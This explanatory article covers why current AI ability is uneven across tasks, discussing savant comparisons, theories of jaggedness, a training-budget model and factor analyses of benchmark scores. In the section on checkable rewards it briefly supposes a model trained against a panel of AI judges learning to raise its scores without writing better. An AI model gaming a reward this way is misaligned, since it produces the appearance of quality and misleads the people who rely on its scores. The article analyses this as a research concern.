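# Narrow and general ability in current AI: how uneven it is, how fast that is expected to change, and what skill it takes to use

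## Narrow skill, general ability and the comparison with savants

A narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) system is competent at one task, or a small family of tasks, and useless at anything else. A system with general ability is competent at many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody prepared it for. For most of the history of computing, every AI system that worked was narrow. The systems that companies sell in 2026 are harder to classify because they do many things, a few of them better than any person, but still fail at things that most people find easy.

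On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified the result within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog.

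Four days after the proof, a Google DeepMind team published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

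Both facts need some qualification. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites press accounts that the proof came from months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude rather than a single request. Kelly and colleagues built their families from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly in the spring of 2026, so their figure shows that the gaps are real but doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user encounters one.

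### From chess programs to language models

The textbook case of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such a program stores the pieces' positions, generates the legal moves, looks many moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, and everything in it refers to chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in plain view of its camera could not make a valid move.

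A large language model starts from a task that is just as specific, predicting text, but unlike Deep Blue it can be used for much more than that task. The model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a vast body of text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*: after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Guessing well here takes grammar and some information about professors and grades. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed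 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, concludes that there is no fixed limit to the set of things one can ask of such a model.

Pretraining alone does not make a useful assistant. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from people who pick the best of several answers. It may also be checkable, meaning that a program can compute it, for example by testing whether code runs or a proof is valid.

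An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Typical tasks include reconciling expenses and booking a venue. The software around the model is called the harness. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as controlling how a model reads files, uses tools and takes actions. In a test, the harness determines what the model sees and remembers, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses. Most of the numbers people quote about AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A different kind of measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

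### Two complaints and three yardsticks

People who call a current model "narrow" may mean that it is jagged or that it is brittle. A jagged model has abilities that are uneven compared with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. For example, it may prove theorems but miscount mugs. A brittle model fails on a task it can normally do because of a change that should not matter, such as a new wording or a rearranged picture. The exam by Kelly and colleagues shows that a model can have one problem without much of the other. Its top five models reached 100% on the lenient version of the family score, which credits success in any of several attempts, but 85.8% on the strict version. On these questions, the models mostly had the ability but did not use it every time.

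The difference between jaggedness and brittleness matters to anyone who relies on the system. Users can learn which tasks a jagged system does badly and avoid them. Brittleness is harder to work around, because a system that handles one request may still fail at a slightly different one.

The term "general" is no clearer. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, had already turned this idea into a grid that grades narrow and general systems separately, by comparison with people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed definition or test.

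| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

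A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "competent" at short essays and simple code but only "emerging" at most other tasks, such as mathematics. Three years later, mathematics is the strongest area. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses can evidently change fast, even if ability remains uneven. The level a system reaches even in its weakest areas is its capability floor, which can stay the same while its strongest areas improve.

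Definitions of the highest level of AI ability vary considerably. Expert surveys often ask about high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model in September 2026. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher and one of the dissenters in Musser's article, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first.

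Bach's complaint belongs with a third yardstick, separate from breadth and level, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what was built into it, how much experience it has had and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. He reasons that with enough data or hand-written rules, a developer can raise performance on almost any known task as high as desired, so high performance is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a task nobody foresaw. Deep Blue scores close to zero by this standard, however well it plays chess. A language model could be broad and expert and still score modestly if it needed a library's worth of text to learn what a person picks up from three examples. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC,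 to measure this efficiency.

### Savants, a paradox and a jagged frontier

Researchers noticed that machine ability was uneven long before chatbots existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are not especially good at it. If he is right, how easy a task feels to people is a bad guide to how easy it is to compute. This is Moravec's paradox, and it still holds in one respect, since 73% of the wrong answers in the exam of Kelly and colleagues were errors of visual perception. It explains less about the mistakes that models make in plain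 text.

Writers often use the savant comparison to make a different point. In 2023, Lynch's *Brilliant but Brittle* described AI systems as savants, brilliant at a single task and unable to handle any other, and predicted that this would not change soon. Its examples were a film recommender that cannot drive a car and chess software that cannot invent a drug. Both are simply narrow AI. ChatGPT, then a few months old, already did not fit the description, because its weakness was that it did a great many tasks only moderately well.

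The philosopher Susan Schneider applies the word "savant" to chatbots. In Schneider's account, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel set out and extend, a "savant system" exceeds ordinary human ability in at least one respect and falls short of it in others, but may still be quite general. So two writers who both call AI a savant may disagree about whether it is narrow. "Savant profile" is a safer term for the pattern of outstanding skill in some areas and marked weakness in others.

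The term "jagged" came into use in the same years and, unlike "savant", does not refer to a medical diagnosis. O'Toole (2026) traced its history in *Phrase*. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment with knowledge workers and described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as hard. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a leading model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within minutes with a link to the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

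People with savant syndrome have a cognitive or developmental disability together with at least one extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date across centuries. The older term, "idiot savant", is offensive, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that it contributed to a stereotype about autistic people, though it never described most of them. Comparing AI to savants helps in one way, because it counters the habit of inferring broad ability from a single impressive performance.

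The comparison with savants is misleading in other ways. The usual picture of a savant is someone with one exceptional skill who struggles with most other things, whereas a 2026 language model is closer to having broad ability with gaps. A calendar savant is also dependable at calendars, so the comparison misses how unreliable a model can be even at tasks it usually does well. Test scores are another problem because, as Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review explains, an IQ test or a bar exam rests on unstated assumptions about the person taking it, such as that this person has not memorized large portions of the internet. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests built for humans, likens the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may return a number even though the arm has no pulse.

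Human ability is uneven too. People have very little working memory, do arithmetic slowly, reason poorly about abstract propositions and fall for optical illusions. They rarely call this profile jagged because they use it as the standard for measuring other profiles.

### Why one error, or one triumph, settles little

Schneider rejects the common assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which would exceed people at practically everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this objection into a general argument. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Both ranges are enormous, and an agent can do well in one part of them and badly in another. Placing agents on a single scale requires listing the kinds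 of task and deciding how much each counts, but there is no single correct list or weighting. Whatever score one scheme gives a system, another equally plausible scheme will give a very different one.

An elementary mistake therefore exposes a blind spot but does not, on its own, refute general ability, any more than optical illusions refute it in humans. For the same reason, a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, is not good evidence of wide competence.

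*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, at 92.4%, so even the best model was unreliable on about one family of questions in thirteen. If ability were a single scale, that would put the model below a schoolchild, but the errors cluster. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions and paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) among the visual errors, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. This looks like a weakness in one ability, which is weak evidence about whether the model can draft a contract.

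The Riemann proof shows exceptional skill in mathematics, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that such talent does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, and that models could solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding. One gap appeared within mathematics itself. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the proof, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that it passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". This is weak evidence of uneven ability, because a proof of that size might defeat any expositor, and by November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, although it still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. Ordinary office work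 provides clearer evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capability.

The argument therefore passes both tests, but it has limits. Some comparisons between systems hold even though no weighting of tasks is privileged. If one system beats another at every task, it comes out ahead under any weighting, and this is roughly true of a 2026 model compared with a 2020 one. The argument also covers only what Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, which is errors on a single task or a small range of tasks. Under their own definition, a long run of failures across unrelated tasks would count against generality.

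The weakest part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is their empirical expectation that abilities will be only weakly correlated in minds built unlike ours. When abilities are strongly correlated, a single number can summarize them with little loss of information. Human test scores are correlated to a considerable degree, and psychologists call the shared dimension the general factor. Researchers can measure how strong the correlations are in language models. The stronger they are, the more a single surprising failure should count as evidence about a model's other abilities.

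## Theories of why AI ability is uneven

How closely a model's abilities correlate depends on how the model acquired them. Researchers have proposed four main causes of unevenness. Models may improve most on tasks where a program can grade their work, or their skills may reflect what developers chose to include in training. They may lack capacities that people have, such as sharp eyesight and lasting memory. Or they may generalize badly, so that training on one task does little to improve performance on others. All four can operate at once, but each would need a different remedy, so how fast the gaps close will depend on which causes are responsible.

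### Rewards that a program can compute

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start the company SSI, described a weakness of the usual form of reinforcement learning in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and training then applies a single score to all of them. The model learns nothing from an attempt until it has a solution to submit, so the method needs many attempts, and only a program can grade millions of them.

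Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, writes that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive rewards for the good ones. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. In another post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy writes that training on checkable rewards became a standard new stage in 2025, and that models began to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how.

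Much ordinary work does not meet the conditions. Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the examples of business strategy, event planning and arranging summer camps for several children in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. A company cannot rerun the past five years under another strategy, and even a good result may have been luck. A summer camp plan is hard for a program to grade without information about the children and their friends, even though making the plan is not intellectually demanding.

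If checkable rewards are the main cause, skills should improve in order of how easily a program can grade them, and a lagging skill should improve sharply once somebody finds a way to score it. Karpathy expects that almost every skill can be scored. In Karpathy and Zhan's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), an onstage interview, he suggested that a panel of language models could judge even writing well enough for training. But a model trained against such a panel may learn to get higher scores without writing any better.

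Rewarding models for answers that can be checked automatically cannot fully explain why their ability is uneven, because they also fail at tasks a program could grade instantly. Karpathy's favorite example is that a model able to restructure 100,000 lines of code will advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, leaving the car at home.

### What developers choose to include

Karpathy concludes that for AI to become good at a skill, there must be both a way to check it and a company that cares about it. Code is valuable, so companies built many practice tasks for it. They skipped other tasks that would have been just as easy to grade, because few customers would pay for the resulting skill.

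Chess shows the effect of pretraining data. GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and many people took this for general progress. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a huge amount of chess to the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, which is a strong club standard. Measuring how much those games improved GPT-4's play would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model that never saw them.

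Sutskever suspects that benchmarks influence the choice of practice tasks. In the early years of pretraining, developers used all the text they could get, so they didn't have to choose. In reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what the model will practice, and researchers who want impressive scores at release may get ideas for tasks from the benchmarks. The model would then do better on the benchmarks than at the work they represent. Developers are fairly open about aiming at particular targets. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, describes a "hill-climbing machine", a process that combines data, practice tasks, rewards and tests in an optimization loop for a specified domain.

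If selection is the main cause, gaps should close quickly but one at a time, in an order that depends on their commercial value and sometimes on how much they embarrass developers. The history of trick questions fits this fairly well. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", developers apparently fixed that, and the car wash question took its place. A weakness of this theory is that it is hard to refute. Companies rarely publish their training data, so anyone can attribute a model's strength to training examples that outsiders cannot inspect.

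### Missing parts

A weakness may also come from something the system lacks, possibly good vision, however well its developers train the rest. Toner points out that in 2024 leading models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A model has to perceive an image before it can reason about it, so poor vision can cause errors in many tasks that have little else in common. The cluster of visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026 fits this pattern.

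Limited memory is another explanation for the unevenness. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so its only record of the current task is the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If the harness deletes part of that text, the model loses that information.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's puzzles, is a set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. Its engineers then noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the record grew too long. When the engineers kept the reasoning and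 summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. They estimated the average human tester's score at 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found the same pattern. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% at the same effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. A different change to the harness had also worked in July. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models write out each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games with their weights unchanged. Much of what had looked like poor reasoning was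 therefore poor record keeping, which was easy to fix.

These repairs give a model memory within a single task, but not the ability to get better at a job over months, which researchers call continual learning. Sutskever considers this ability central to human competence, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning whatever the job requires. He therefore imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that already knows every job.

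If missing parts are the main cause, supplying one should suddenly improve performance on every task that depends on it, including tasks no developer had in mind, whereas patching one trick question after another would produce steady progress.

### Weak generalization

Sutskever's best-known claim is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One symptom at the time of the interview was a coding model that fixed one bug by introducing another, then brought back the first when the user complained. He explains the problem by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every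 contest problem they can find and generate variations to train on.

The student analogy describes the difference but doesn't explain it. When Sutskever was asked what the second student has, he could only call it the "it" factor. A comparison with evolution explains more. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution gave them a head start in seeing and moving, as Moravec described. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them from far less material than models need, and their knowledge is more robust. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning, and that machines could have one too.

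Part of that method may be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. A learner with good estimates can correct a mistake in the middle of a task. Sutskever thinks value functions would make training more efficient but grants that developers could reach the same results more slowly without them. So a value function alone would not close the gap in generalization.

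Weak generalization also makes the other causes worse. If practice at coding easily improved a model's wedding planning, it would hardly matter that a program can grade only the code, or that developers cared more about coding. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026) quotes Chollet as denying that AI has general intelligence: "What it has is a lot of different skills." *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous year's competition, likewise concluded that a model's reasoning was still limited by what its training covered, whereas people can reason far beyond what they know.

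Later evidence has weakened this theory. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve its new games would need more exploration than people do. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. At least in games of this type, a model can now learn unfamiliar rules from very little experience. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs don't. Sutskever's complaint was also mainly about how much training it takes to produce a dependable skill, which the number of actions in a game doesn't measure.

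### A model of limited training effort

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, express several of these ideas mathematically. They treat each skill as a function of the model's adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps, and each step raises a skill to the extent that it points in the direction that would improve that skill. Their argument needs a few definitions:

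- A skill's *effort share* in a step is the size of the change in that skill divided by the total size of the changes in all skills.
- The *budget*, B, is the total length of all the steps. Dividing each step according to the effort shares gives every skill a weight, W, and the weights add up to B.
- *Jaggedness*, J, is the variance of the gains: the average squared difference between each skill's gain and the mean gain.

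The finite-budget theorem assumes that no step makes any skill worse and that each unit of weight buys a gain of at least α and at most β. Apart from small errors, the total gain across all skills is then at most β × B, and each skill gains at least α × W. Because the budget is fixed, a developer with limited training time can give one skill more weight only by taking weight from the others, which lowers their guaranteed gain. Those skills may still gain more than the guaranteed minimum.

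How training one skill affects another depends on their coupling, κ, which measures how far the two skills need the same changes to the model. κ is 1 if the best direction of change for one skill is also the best for the other, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. When skills share structure, κ is positive and training one improves the other. Coding and event planning, for example, both involve working out what has to happen before what. If training on code improves a part of the network that handles such dependencies in general, planning should improve too.

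Suppose a developer can take ten steps and uses eight to improve coding and two to improve event planning. Each step raises the skill it targets by 1 point and the other skill by κ points.

| Coupling κ | Gain in coding | Gain in planning | Jaggedness J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 (shared structure) | 9 | 6 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 (conflict) | 7 | −2 | 20.25 |

With a coupling of 0.5, planning gains 2 points from its own steps and 4 from the eight coding steps. Both skills end up higher than they would if they were unrelated, and the gap between them halves. Moving one more step from planning to coding still reduces the gain in planning from 6 to 5.5. The division of steps stops mattering only at a coupling of 1. The theorem doesn't cover the row with conflict, because planning gets worse there, but Shu and Wei's separate result on coupling does.

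The theorem shows that such a tradeoff is possible under its assumptions, but it does not measure any real model. Part of it is also close to true by definition, because Shu and Wei define effort by the change it produces, so uneven effort almost inevitably brings uneven gains. How strongly real skills are coupled and how fast budgets grow remain open empirical questions. Shu and Wei also admit that there is no unique list of skills to put into the formulas. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same difficulty about any single scale of intelligence.

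Shu and Wei's model still helps relate the causes to one another. Checkable rewards and the choice of data determine how developers divide their effort, and weak generalization amounts to low coupling. The model doesn't account for missing parts, since no division of effort helps an AI system whose harness keeps deleting its reasoning. Shu and Wei also predict that uneven effort early in training should forecast later unevenness better than model size does, and developers could test this.

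### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects AI to keep improving but still fail in important ways, and many of the reasons lie in the work itself. A codebase is all text, so a user can paste it into a model. Managing finances at CSET is harder to give to a model, because Toner's colleague who does it has to deal with several awkward web portals, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to call for an exception. People also attack systems that face the open web or serve an army, whereas nobody is trying to make a scientist's AI research assistant fail. Other work depends on physical experience. A senior chemist could give advice by video call, so the task looks purely cognitive, but the advice draws on decades of handling equipment.

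This claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and could be very disruptive long before then.

Toner points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the opposite view. A chart in his essay *Situational Awareness* shows a single line rising from GPT-2, labeled as a preschooler, through GPT-4, a smart high schooler, to an automated AI researcher. The argument is that once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it still does badly. The economist Alex Imas thinks the gaps are shrinking even without that step, and told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026.

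Toner's obstacles seem less serious if AI systems can learn on the job. A new employee at Georgetown doesn't know whom to call either, but finds out within a few months. Patel adds that copies of one model could learn many different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which no human apprentice can do. Knowledge that exists only in people's heads would then slow AI down but not stop it. This argument works well for missing context but poorly for tasks with opponents, because attackers also learn.

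Aschenbrenner's position has a different weakness, which is that an automated researcher still has to find out whether a change worked. In business strategy, the lack of a usable score already held back progress. Improvement in weaker skills does not guarantee a smaller gap, either. If the developer in the two-skill example doubles the budget and keeps the same split, unrelated skills gain 16 and 4 points instead of 8 and 2. The weaker skill gains twice as much, but the gap between them also doubles. Shu and Wei similarly predict that scaling up real systems with the same narrow training goal will raise performance broadly but leave it uneven.

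Chollet and Sutskever attribute the unevenness to current methods, so they think the gaps can be closed, but not by scale alone. Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he sees the field moving toward systems that adapt to new problems. Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

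Results on Chollet's own games pose a problem for this position. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed them in September. Chollet could fairly reply that Astra is already an adaptive system. ARC Prize saw it reduce each game to rules in its own shorthand and use them to plan, which is close to what Chollet had asked for. The better method may have partly arrived, but AI ability was still uneven two months later, as the exam by Kelly and colleagues showed.

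So far, the evidence supports the view that particular gaps will close. Gaps caused by a missing component or neglected data have sometimes taken only months to fix. There is much less evidence about work that nobody can score, partly because progress on it is hard to measure.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The theories disagree most clearly about how a model performs on tasks it has not practiced. Suppose researchers find a skill that a program can easily grade but no developer has cared about, such as fitting luggage from a written list into a car trunk. They take a model with downloadable weights that is bad at this skill, and set aside some related tasks, such as arranging furniture from a written description. One of these should be a task that only people can grade, such as judging whether the resulting room would be pleasant to live in.

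They first give the model better memory and tools without any training. If it can then pack the car, it had failed because it lacked those parts. If it still can't, they train it on packing alone and then test it on the furniture tasks. If only packing improves, weak generalization is the main problem, and developers will have to keep closing gaps one by one. If the furniture tasks that a program can grade also improve, the skills share structure and the original gap came from what developers left out of training, so broader training should make the model's abilities more even. The judgments about the room would then show whether practice with checkable rewards also improves work that no program can check.

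## Statistical measures of breadth and unevenness

An experiment of that kind follows one model through training, which takes money and access to the model's weights. Researchers can run a cheaper check with existing test scores. When they compare many models, they find that abilities are closely linked, so models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. But when they compare one model's scores with people's, they find large gaps between where it stands out and where it falls short. These two results are statistically compatible.

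### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the models' coding scores rise in exact step with their mathematics scores, 0 if the mathematics scores don't help predict the coding scores, and negative if models with higher mathematics scores tend to have lower coding scores. Ten tests make 45 pairs, each with its own correlation. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores in the early twentieth century, is a way to summarize these correlations.

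The method first puts all the tests on one scale. It subtracts the average for the test from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. It then supposes that every model has a single general score, g, and that its result on a test is

result = λ × g + remainder.

Here λ is the test's loading, which is how strongly the test depends on g. If the remainders on different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so researchers can estimate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose three tests correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce these correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that g accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.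 If no set of loadings comes close to the real correlations, researchers add a second factor, and then perhaps a third.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in ability between language models. In "Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities" (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) fitted the data better than one. In "Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models" (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

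The link looks stronger in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A comparison with random numbers supported only one factor. That factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

A percentage like this depends partly on the method. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If k tests all correlate equally, at r, this first component's share of the total variation is

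(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For 12 tests with r = 0.73, the share is (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12, or 75%. Twelve unrelated tests would still give 1/12, or 8%, because the sum includes variation specific to each test. Factor analysis excludes that variation, so a single factor's share is r, here 73%. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found by factor analysis therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.75, well above the 0.56 from 2023. But the two studies used different tests and models, so the difference may not be a trend.

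The remaining 25% of the variance corresponds to half of the standard deviation, so predicting a model's result on a typical benchmark from its general score leaves an error about half as large as the usual spread between models. A model can therefore be clearly better or worse at one thing than expected from its general score. Still, the correlations on these benchmarks are strong, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected only weak ones in minds built unlike ours.

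### Epoch's index and what it leaves over

Epoch AI publishes a scale based on the general factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets the curve's steepness. Because every benchmark has its own difficulty, Epoch can rank models that never took the same tests, if enough other models took overlapping sets of tests to link them.

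The scale has no natural zero, and Epoch fixes GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, about 159 to 165, includes the estimate for Claude Fable 5, so it is unclear which of the two is ahead, though both are clearly ahead of GPT-5.

In "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" (November 2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns in the score differences that the main dimension leaves unexplained. The next dimension separated models that were relatively good at agentic work but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were at one end. A year later a Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a developer's characteristic weakness can evidently disappear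 quickly. Like the main dimension, the second measures only differences between models, so it cannot show weaknesses that all of them share.

### Why the scores rise together

A general factor does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Scores on different tests might correlate simply because some models are bigger than others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this objection to the earlier factor analyses. Those methods were designed for people, who have no equivalent to the number of adjustable values in a neural network. The methods therefore do not account for that number, and the "ability" they extract may mostly measure model size.

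Size alone could explain almost all of the 0.73 correlation in the example above. If size is the only thing two tests share, their correlation is the product of each test's correlation with size, so two tests that each correlate with size at 0.85 would correlate with each other at 0.72. Similarly, running speed and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though running doesn't draw on vocabulary.

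Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, and these produce the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns applied this model to results from a public leaderboard. The model also fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that reward simplicity, and it predicted unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This is good evidence that size inflates the general factor, at least for the mostly older and smaller AI models on that leaderboard.

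Despite this objection, someone replacing a small old model with a large new one can still expect improvement at nearly everything. But the best models released around the same time differ much less in size and training effort, so the correlations among them are probably weaker and a surprising failure is a poorer guide to a model's other skills.

Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Companies release several versions of the same model, smaller developers modify other companies' models, and many developers train on the same text. Of the eight models that Epoch lists at the frontier of its index from August 2025 to June 2026, six are versions of GPT-5. A sample of 156 models may therefore provide far fewer than 156 independent pieces of evidence. If one family is strong at both law and physics, its many members will strengthen the correlation between the two skills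 even if they are unrelated. Repeating the analysis with one model per family would show how much this affects the results.

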